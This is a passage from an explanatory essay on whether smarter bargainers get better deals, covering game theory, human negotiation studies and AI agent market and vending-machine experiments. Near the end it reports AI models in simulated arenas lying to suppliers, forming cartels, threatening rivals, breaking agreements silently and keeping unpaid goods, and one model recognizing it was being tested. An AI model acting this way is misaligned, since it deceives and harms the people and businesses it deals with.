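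In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a customer's behalf. Amazon said in its complaint (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) that Comet put customers' data at risk, made shopping on its site worse and posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. It also said that when it tried to block Comet, Perplexity got around the block with an update within a day. If so, anyone trying to exclude an agent that can pass for an ordinary customer could face the same difficulty.

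Perplexity replied in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that a software agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. It argued that Amazon's real motive was to keep showing people advertisements and sponsored products. A shopper who never looks at advertisements is less profitable to Amazon, just as a card counter is less profitable to a casino. If Perplexity was right about the motive, this is the closest of these cases to a fear of being outbargained, although software doesn't need great intelligence to ignore an advertisement.

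Chinese AI models show how hard it is to keep AI out when nobody controls the supply. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two congressional committees warned in November that American companies were widely adopting these models, which the chairs considered a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies liked the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize.

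These Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so people don't fear them for superior ability, but the case has the structure of the collective action problem. A company that uses one keeps all the savings, while any damage to national security falls mostly on others. The government also can't withdraw these models as it withdrew Anthropic's, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

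The committee chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, which suggests that companies are already coming to depend on them. They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Most private companies could still use the cheaper models under such a ban.

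## Does the cleverer side get the better of a bargain?

Weaker parties who can't or won't shut out a far more capable one have to agree on terms with it. If very high intelligence guarantees success, the capable party should get most of the gains from the deal. But the two best-known economic models of bargaining don't include intelligence. In both, the terms depend on what each side could get elsewhere and how much it loses by waiting.

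### What sets the terms

John Nash published one of these models in 1950. Suppose that Ann and Bob can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, Ann gets $20 from another source and Bob gets nothing. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. For example, it should leave none of the money unclaimed, and it should treat two people in identical positions equally. He proved that only one agreement meets them all, the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If both care only about money and Ann gets x, that product is

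(x − 20)(100 − x),

which is largest when x = 60. Ann therefore gets $60 and Bob gets $40. Each receives an outside option plus half of the $80 surplus.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling itself. Ann and Bob take turns proposing a division, and neither has an outside option. Waiting costs them both something, because a dollar in the next round is worth only 95 cents to Ann now and 90 cents to Bob. Let A be the share that Ann claims when it is her turn, and B the share that Bob claims when it is his. Each leaves the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

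1 − A = 0.9B and 1 − B = 0.95A.

Solving these gives A = 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. Ann proposes that share for herself and Bob accepts at once. If Bob proposes first, she still gets about 66%, so her patience helps her much more than the first move does.

An outside option can be useless in this kind of haggling. If Ann could walk out and collect $20, Bob could ignore her threat to leave, because she expects far more by staying. If she could collect $80 elsewhere, he would have to give her at least that much.

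These models leave out intelligence partly by assumption. Nash assumed that the two sides were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences. In 1953 he argued that "bargaining ability" should make no difference among people who are intelligent enough and fully informed, because the term suggests a talent for duping others. Real bargainers are seldom fully informed, so a cleverer one can still gain by changing the figures that go into the model.

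In Nash's example, Ann could look for a better alternative. If she finds one worth $40, her share rises from $60 to $70, and if she finds one worth $80, it rises to $90. An agent very good at finding alternatives could therefore take almost all of the $100, but the deal would then matter little to it, since it could do nearly as well elsewhere.

Ann could also see through a bluff. Suppose Bob pretends that somebody else has offered him $30. If she believes him, she will think the surplus is only $50 and settle for $45, which is $15 less than she would get if she recognized the lie.

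Or she could invent better terms. If she finds a way to make the deal worth $140 instead of $100, she gets $80 and Bob gets $60. Bob gains as much from her idea as she does, so it makes her richer without giving her a larger share of the surplus.

Fast thinking can also work like patience. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam study a game in which one player picks a number and the other tries to find its prime factors. The players' payoffs shrink with the time they spend computing, so a faster computer has the same effect as greater patience. They expect the player with the faster computer or more patience to win. A far more capable agent might have this advantage in a negotiation that required a lot of calculation, such as a merger, but dividing $100 requires very little.

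### When it helps to be unable to yield

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by making themselves unable to give way. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller could get $16,000 from anyone else. They could agree on any price in between. But before they meet, the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would lose more on the bet than he gained from the house. The buyer needs no skill at arguing, because the seller has nothing to gain by holding out once he has seen the contract.

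A forum post about the book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, quotes more ordinary examples. A company that uses a collection agency to recover its debts can no longer hear the debtors' pleas or threats. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims, because a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening people whom the penalty deters from paying.

A cleverer bargainer may think of better ways to commit itself to a demand, but people may suspect it of having kept a way out. They will more easily believe that someone stubborn or limited really can't give way. Committing to a demand is also risky, because two sides that commit to incompatible demands lose the deal.

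In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013), Lior Seeman shows how a lack of ability can have the same effect as Schelling's bet. Two players each receive the same large number to factor. A player who factors it gets 1, and one who leaves the work to the other gets 3. If neither factors it, both lose 10. This is a form of chicken, the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

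Suppose Ann's computer is too slow to factor the number, while Bob has a quantum computer that can do it easily. Bob knows she can't do the work, so he does it himself, and he gets 1 while she gets 3. If somebody then gives Ann a quantum computer too, Bob can refuse to do the work and expect her to do it. The game now has three equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player could gain by changing course alone. Ann gets 3 in one of them, as before, but only 1 on average in each of the others. Seeman concludes that she would turn down the free computer. This judgment is cautious because it compares the worst outcomes, and she might still get 3 if she accepted.

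Seeman's other example is about free riding. Two students have a joint assignment with ten questions, each of which requires the answer to the one before. Both students get a point for every question that either of them solves, but they can't exchange work before the deadline. The abler student finds every question easy, and solving each one takes effort equal to 0.1 points. The weaker student finds the first seven just as easy, but each of the last three would take him effort equal to 1.1 points, more than the one point he would earn.

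So he will never do more than seven questions. If the more able student leaves the work to him, she gets at most 7, but if she does all ten questions herself, she gets 9. She therefore does them all, and he gets 10 for doing nothing. If he became as able as she is, he might end up doing all the work and getting 9 instead. Seeman adds that this can give people a reason to seem less able than they are.

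These disadvantages of ability disappear when the players' interests are completely opposed. Seeman proves that in a two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, making a player's options better or easier to carry out can't lower what that player gets in equilibrium. So although Stu Ungar's skill at gin rummy could drive away opponents, it couldn't hurt him once someone sat down to play.

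### Simple players against unlimited ones

When players repeat Chicken many times, a clever player can study its opponent. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet considered a player with no limits on its reasoning and an opponent that had to play like a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its next move, and the other player's move then determines which state it enters. A machine that copies the other player's last move needs only two states.

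Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player has a strategy that is best against every automaton of the kind they studied. Roughly, it experiments until it has worked out how the automaton behaves, then plays the best response. But this makes the unlimited player predictable, so the limited player can "blackmail" its cleverer opponent by choosing an automaton to which the best response is to give in.

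For example, suppose Seeman's game is repeated and one player is a program that always dares, meaning that it never factors the number. Two flexible players could take turns factoring it and average 2 points each per round. But a clever player soon learns that the program will never take a turn. The clever player can then either give in, which earns it 1 point a round and the program 3, or refuse and lose 10. Refusing for ten rounds to change the program's behavior would leave the clever player 110 points worse off than giving in, and it wouldn't work because the program can't learn.

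In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the limited player can't blackmail its opponent. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can then hold any automaton down to the minimum the automaton can guarantee itself. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Once the unlimited player has worked out the automaton's pattern, it wins every round. The weaker side's best defense would be to toss its coin, which breaks even on average against any opponent, but the automata in Gilboa and Samet's model can't act at random.

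Working out the pattern can also take a very long time. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, compares matching pennies with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The number of rounds needed to learn an automaton's behavior grows only moderately with its number of states in matching pennies, but can grow exponentially in the prisoner's dilemma.

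This is because an automaton in the prisoner's dilemma can withhold a reward until its opponent gives a password. With 21 states, it can defect until the opponent has played a particular sequence of 20 moves, out of about a million possible sequences. Whatever strategy the clever player uses, there is a password that the strategy won't find in the first million rounds. Greater intelligence is little help in guessing a password that follows no pattern.

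Experimenting can also be dangerous. Fortnow and Whang point out that a "vengeful" opponent might punish a player forever for one early move. Gilboa and Samet excluded such opponents by considering only automata that can get from any state to any other. To extend the result to vengeful opponents, Fortnow and Whang had to give the clever player a grace period, so that its mistakes in the early rounds don't count against it.

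In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Elchanan Ben-Porath studied repeated zero-sum games in which both players are automata but one is larger. He found that as both grow, the average result approaches what the players would get from playing the game once, even if the larger automaton's size is a polynomial of the smaller one's, such as its cube. In matching pennies, this means breaking even. The smaller player can choose at random among so many automata that the larger one is not big enough to prepare for them all.

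The number of states grows very fast with memory. A program with 10 bits of memory can be in about 1,000 different states, and one with 30 bits can be in about a billion, so tripling the memory cubes the number of states. A thousand times as much memory would raise the number of states to the thousandth power, which is still a polynomial, so Ben-Porath's result covers that advantage too. But the result describes what happens as both players grow, so it doesn't cover the case where one player's memory stays small while a far more capable opponent's keeps growing.

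### Extortion and how people respond to it

Simple strategies can also force an unequal split in the prisoner's dilemma, as William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. Suppose each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Press and Dyson found strategies that fix the ratio between the players' gains, where a player's gain is their average score minus the 1 point for mutual defection. The rule below, one of their examples, makes the gain of the player using it, the extortioner, three times the opponent's.

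| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 points and the opponent averages 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the 1 point an opponent gets by always defecting. An opponent who wants as many points as possible should therefore always cooperate, although the extortioner gains three times as much.

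The extortioner doesn't have to be clever, since it remembers only the last round and follows four fixed probabilities. Press and Dyson showed that an opponent with a much longer memory still can't change the ratio. As in chicken, a player who adapts does worse than one who sticks to a fixed strategy.

But the opponent can refuse to cooperate fully. Because gains are fixed at three to one, the extortioner then loses three points for every point the opponent gives up. If the opponent's average falls from 1.91 to below 1.67, the extortioner gets less than the 3 points it could have had from mutual cooperation. Two extortioners who use this rule against each other both end up with 1 point.

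Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) had people play repeatedly against computer programs that followed either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people punished them by refusing to cooperate fully. Doing so lowered people's own earnings, but it lowered the programs' earnings by more.

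People don't always hold out against extortion. In a 2016 experiment by Zhijian Wang and colleagues, participants knew they were playing against a computer and had much longer to learn how it behaved. Under those conditions, extortion earned the programs more than generosity did. People may see little point in punishing a machine that won't change its behavior. If so, an AI could extort them more easily than another person could.

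People who refuse unfair terms can be good at arithmetic. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* reports an experiment in which participants who answered more of five mathematical questions correctly earned more overall. But they also set higher minimums for the offers they would accept, even though accepting any offer above zero would have earned them more.

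### Intelligence in human negotiations

Researchers have also compared negotiators' results with their scores on ability tests. In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman report two experiments with management students. They measured the students' cognitive ability by their scores on the GMAT, a test of verbal and mathematical skills for business school applicants.

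In one experiment on distributive bargaining, 184 pairs of students haggled over the price of an industrial product. The seller could accept no less than $10 a unit and the buyer could pay no more than $35, which left a range of $25 to bargain over. A small part of each student's course grade depended on how well they did.

Cognitive ability made no detectable difference. Its correlation with economic gain was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures don't rule out a small advantage, which for buyers could be as much as about $1.40 a unit for each 55 points on the GMAT (one standard deviation in this group). That could be worth a lot on a large order, but it is far short of most of the $25.

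Negotiators' target prices mattered much more. The targets they said they had set beforehand correlated with gain at 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers. They reported these targets afterwards, so the result may have affected how some of them remembered their targets. Sellers with higher GMAT scores weren't more ambitious and, if anything, opened with lower demands.

Outgoing people tended to do worse. Barry and Friedman picked out 34 pairs in which one person was much more outgoing than the other. The average price was $18.01 when the seller was the outgoing one and $23.07 when the buyer was, a difference of about $5 in favor of the more reserved person. The other side's first offer seemed to influence outgoing people more, and they made counteroffers closer to it.

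The task in the other experiment left more room for intelligence to help. In each of 49 pairs, one student represented the developer of a new shopping mall and the other represented a large store that might move in. They had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could use its space or rent it to others. They had no menu of options, so they had to invent their own and judge what each was worth. Two doctoral students then rated the 43 resulting agreements.

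Pairs with higher combined GMAT scores reached agreements that were better for the two sides taken together, with a correlation of 0.40. Having one high scorer in the pair helped, and having two helped more. The combined rating averaged 8 overall, 8.94 for pairs with two high scorers, 7.97 for mixed pairs and 7.50 for pairs with two low scorers.

However, the able negotiators didn't keep this extra value for themselves. The developer's GMAT score had a correlation of 0.50 with the store's result and −0.26 with the developer's own, though the negative correlation could be due to chance. The store negotiator's score had no clear relationship with either side's result. In Nash's model, Ann and Bob split the benefit of her better idea equally, but here most of the benefit of the developer's intelligence went to the store. This finding comes from only about 40 pairs, so it needs confirmation before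 anyone concludes that clever people give too much away.

Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, found no benefit from intelligence even for the two sides combined. They had 65 pairs negotiate a job contract with eight issues, including salary, vacation days and moving expenses. Each issue had five possible settlements, worth different numbers of points to the recruiter and the employee. The two sides had opposite interests on some issues, wanted the same thing on others, and could both gain by trading concessions on the rest. Participants earned money for their points, about 19 Swiss francs on average, but received none of this money if they failed to agree within 30 minutes.

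Scores on a 20-minute reasoning test predicted neither the points a pair earned together nor the points each person earned. The experiment was too small to detect weak effects reliably, but it did detect some for emotion recognition. When recruiters were better at recognizing emotions from short video clips, both the pair's total and the employee's own points were higher.

Again the other side benefited. Recruiters who recognized emotions well earned neither more nor less than others. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that such people use what they notice partly to accommodate their partner. Skill at reading people can therefore be useful in a negotiation without being used against the other side. An agent with the same skill and no concern for its partner might use it very differently.

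### Why the studies disagree

These experiments found little sign that intelligence wins people a larger share, but a broader review found more evidence that it matters. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) combined the results of many negotiation studies. They found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits help to predict results, and they rejected the long-standing view that individual differences hardly matter. The outcomes they examined included each side's own economic result, the joint result and how satisfied people felt.

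These findings are compatible if the benefit of intelligence depends on what a negotiation leaves people to work out. In the price experiment, Barry and Friedman told the participants their limits and what they needed to achieve. There were no alternatives to find and no terms to invent, so an able negotiator had few ways to change the figures in Nash's model. The mall negotiation left people much more to work out. The job contract was complicated, but its 40 possible settlements were fixed in advance, so nobody could add a better one.

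Schlegel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between their result and Barry and Friedman's. They also suggest that the GMAT covers skills that their reasoning test doesn't, such as interpreting graphs, and that intelligence may help more once people have several negotiations to learn from. *The Smart Negotiator*, a theoretical paper by Ingrid Fulmer and Bruce Barry, had predicted that cognitive ability would matter most in complex negotiations where people have to adapt quickly.

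If that is right, laboratory experiments may underestimate how much intelligence helps. Outside the laboratory, negotiators can spend weeks finding other buyers, studying the other side and drafting new terms. Sharma and colleagues found that individual differences had stronger effects in field data than in laboratory studies. People outside the laboratory can also choose whom to deal with. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists this choice among the ways that both sides' characteristics shape the outcome. An able negotiator might look for easier opponents, but might also scare some of them away.

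There is good evidence that some people are consistently better negotiators than others, whatever the reason. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes an experiment in which Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with everyone else in the group, using a different exercise each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. This let the researchers separate a student's own skill from the luck of having an easy partner. In their 2008 paper, they reported that consistent individual differences explained 46% of the variation in economic results.

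But intelligence doesn't seem to be the main source of this skill. Elfenbein's review *Individual Differences in Negotiation* concludes that the most reliable predictors are positive expectations and comfort with negotiating, both of which people can change. Intelligence and creativity help mainly with agreements that benefit both sides. *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation* (Sharma, 2015) found that assertiveness and compassion predicted results even after accounting for cognitive intelligence.

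Sharma also reviewed studies of emotion in negotiation. Negotiators who showed anger won more concessions, but their partners trusted them less and were less willing to work with them again. As with a reputation for toughness, a tactic that wins one negotiation can make the next one harder. The lost trust matters to a supplier who has to renew a contract every year, though not to a car buyer who will never see the dealer again.

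Bargaining skill can carry over from private life to business. *Driving a Bargain* (2024) measures managers' skill by comparing what they paid for their own cars with what others paid for the same kind of car with similar mileage, at the same dealership in the same month. Managers who got better prices on cars also tended to do better when buying or selling homes, and they won better reimbursement rates for identical procedures in their business contracts. Their skill was persistent and was linked to family background, including culture, immigrant status and wealth at birth. Part of bargaining skill may therefore be a habit learned at home, such as being willing to ask for a lower price.

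## Do stronger AI models get more out of negotiations and business?

Researchers can roughly isolate the effect of a negotiator's intelligence by replacing one AI model with another and keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with people. Anthropic did this in Project Deal, its trial market, where the stronger of two models got people better deals.

### One office market, run four times

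In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone.

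Anthropic ran four copies of this market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

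In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same items, Opus got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. If the two effects add up, a Haiku agent buying from Opus would pay about $5 more than an Opus agent buying from Haiku, which is a quarter of the average price of about $20.

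People rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Because nobody knew which agents were stronger, nobody could have shunned them.

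Some people told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either. The agents followed their instructions, and when one employee asked for the style of a cowboy down on his luck, his agent kept it up throughout.

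The participants were volunteers at an AI company, trading cheap things with colleagues in a market that Anthropic hadn't made especially competitive. The price comparison covers only completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding promising deals, the comparison may overstate how well it haggled. The experiment included only two models, so it can't show whether the advantage keeps growing as models improve.

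### When a better model wins a larger share

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared nine models haggling over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Only the seller knew the wholesale price. They used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as a baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | When it bought, it paid | When it sold, it received |
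|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 1% more | 7% less |

The sellers' costs stayed the same, so their profits fell by a larger percentage than their receipts. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The largest had 64 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. The larger versions generally got better prices in both roles.

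Weaker models did worse partly because they made plain errors. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the listed one. A stronger model gains from such mistakes only when its opponents make them, so its advantage should shrink against opponents that are merely competent.

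*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a supply contract to test whether better models make deals more valuable, which a negotiation over a single price can't show. A buyer who knows whether demand will be high or low orders goods from a seller who doesn't. The quantity they agree on determines the surplus, and the payment divides it. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 of these negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

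When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the best model from each company achieved 98.9% of the largest possible surplus on average, and the weakest achieved 91.0%. In 19% of negotiations, the weakest models also broke their instructions by signing contracts that lost money for one side, which the best models never did.

Capability also affected how two OpenAI models divided the surplus. When GPT-5.2 (December 2025) sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini (August 2025), it kept 65%. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept only 48%. But capability was a poor guide to the split when the best models from different companies negotiated. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025).

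| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 79% |

Gemini did best overall. Qwen got about 60% of the surplus as a buyer but only 27% as a seller. It could work out good contracts, since two copies of it achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus, slightly more than two copies of GPT-5.2. But it conceded too much when selling, and when it sold to a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus.

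Patience mattered more than capability or company. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each of them as the rounds went by. In the negotiations between companies, buyers got 81% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the sellers, and 46% when the sellers were much more patient. Rubinstein's bargaining theory predicts a difference in the same direction, but a much larger one.

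The patience in these experiments was a number in the agent's instructions, which a company can choose. A company might therefore gain more by telling its agent to act as if it could wait than by paying for a better model. But each agent in the experiments knew the other's number and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real supplier might not believe that a buyer with empty shelves can wait.

### Tests against a programmed opponent

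When two models negotiate with each other, it is unclear whether a good result for one comes from its own skill or the other's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 13 models haggle with the same program, which followed fixed rules that the models couldn't see. Each model went through 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept.

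Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) won 69% of the surplus on average, the most of any model. GPT-4o-mini (2024) won 19%, less than half the share earned by a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The other eleven models, all from 2026, won between 52% and 69%. Nearly all of them closed almost every deal they could, so they differed mainly in the terms they got.

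Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) won 66%, slightly less than the version before it, while GPT-5.5 (2026) won 61%, up from 53% for GPT-5.4 (2026).

The differences add up over many deals. Across 192 business scenarios, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, about $20,000 more than the best simple rule. Zhang and colleagues also linked deals into longer sessions in which each agent had to cover its running costs. The five strongest models never went bankrupt, but GPT-4o-mini did in half of its sessions.

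### Knowing what the other side wants

A far more capable agent would presumably be very good at working out what other people want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing this helps a model bargain. Two copies of Qwen3-235B (April 2025) negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term.

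In some negotiations, one or both sides received a list ranking the other's priorities. A good negotiator could, for example, use the list to offer the buyer a color he badly wanted and ask for a higher price in return. The table shows the average results on a scale where 0 is the worst deal a side would consider and 1 is its ideal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
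|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did clearly better. The seller did slightly worse, though this could be due to chance. A perfect strategist in the seller's place would have found the deal it liked best among those the buyer would only just accept.

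The sellers understood the list. Their written reasoning often named the buyer's priorities correctly, and they moved their offers toward what the buyer wanted, but they got little in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The final price depended much more on the first figure mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

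Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This didn't bring the deals closer to the best ones available, and among agents with lists, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Stating one sensible trade is apparently easier than planning a series of them while the other side does the same.

Reading the other side well can therefore help the other side, as happened with recruiters who were good at recognizing emotions. But the researchers studied one model from 2025, which they also checked against DeepSeek-R1, so the weakness may not last. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in newer models. All 13 models they tested won less when the programmed opponent's messages revealed its attitude, apparently because friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

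Zhang and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 accurate probabilities for its opponent's limit, urgency and style, but its results barely improved. When they told it the true values, it did as well as the best strategy they had calculated. A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can hold out for a price close to it. Knowing the true values barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which couldn't use them to make good offers.

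One experiment suggests that better models don't bargain better. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. When the researchers gave one side better alternatives and more time, the models hardly reacted. When given details of the local market, GPT-4o-mini typically agreed on $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano on about $235,000, whichever side had the stronger position.

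But each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so a low price helped one copy as much as it hurt the other. The experiment shows that these models ignored their bargaining position, but it did not test whether a better model would beat a worse one. It also included none of the leading models of its time.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and o3-mini (January 2025) made a profit in most runs. But every model failed in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered.

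Andon Labs, which created the test, later added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. A model now starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The February figures below come from Futurism, a technology news site, and the rest come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its later post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

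| Model | Results out by (2026) | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |

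The best result nearly doubled between February and September. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and the best result was still only a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, not the result of a person playing.

Progress has been uneven, especially among Anthropic's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a model from May, did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, paid honest ones about twice as much and often left its machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs had it reason less. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost track of things.

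Training may explain some of this. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents before releasing Opus 4.8. Andon Labs thought this training had made earlier models more profitable and more dishonest. If so, business skill depends partly on specific training, and a model can get worse at business while improving at other things.

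Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most advanced models in November 2026, ranked only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine business for a year. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were part of a setup, and some of its suspicions were right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But recognizing the test didn't make it good at running the business. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly.

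### Does cheating pay?

Andon Labs also runs an arena in which several models compete by running vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and make agreements, so they can also cheat each other.

Opus 5 lied to suppliers, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that it broke 11 agreements in the July arena, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, another model released that summer. After abandoning a deal with Kimi, Opus said nothing about it for a week while Kimi kept its side of the deal. Yet Opus finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400, while Kimi finished with about $3,200.

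Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five arena runs in which an earlier model, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), was the only one to propose fixing prices. Fable 5 still finished last, behind GPT-5.5, which never agreed to fix prices, and Opus 4.8, which sometimes did.

These results come from only a few runs, and they don't show that honesty leads to better results. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September, including GPT-6 Sol, deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and won three of its four arena games. The simulation also leaves out most of the real-world penalties for such behavior. A real supplier could sue or warn other suppliers, and others might then refuse to deal with the cheat.

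### Real shops and real money

Models have done worse with real customers. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase because the model made mistakes and gave discounts that customers talked it into. The second phase went better, but Anthropic changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of work at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the better model helped.

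Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded another AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock, and they didn't need to be more intelligent than the model to do it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a larger Andon Labs project, a shop in San Francisco that had no customers and was losing money when a journalist visited.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to come up with a business as well as run it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, among the leading models of late 2026, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. One of the businesses, which sold funeral programs with same-day delivery, made two sales and lost $503.

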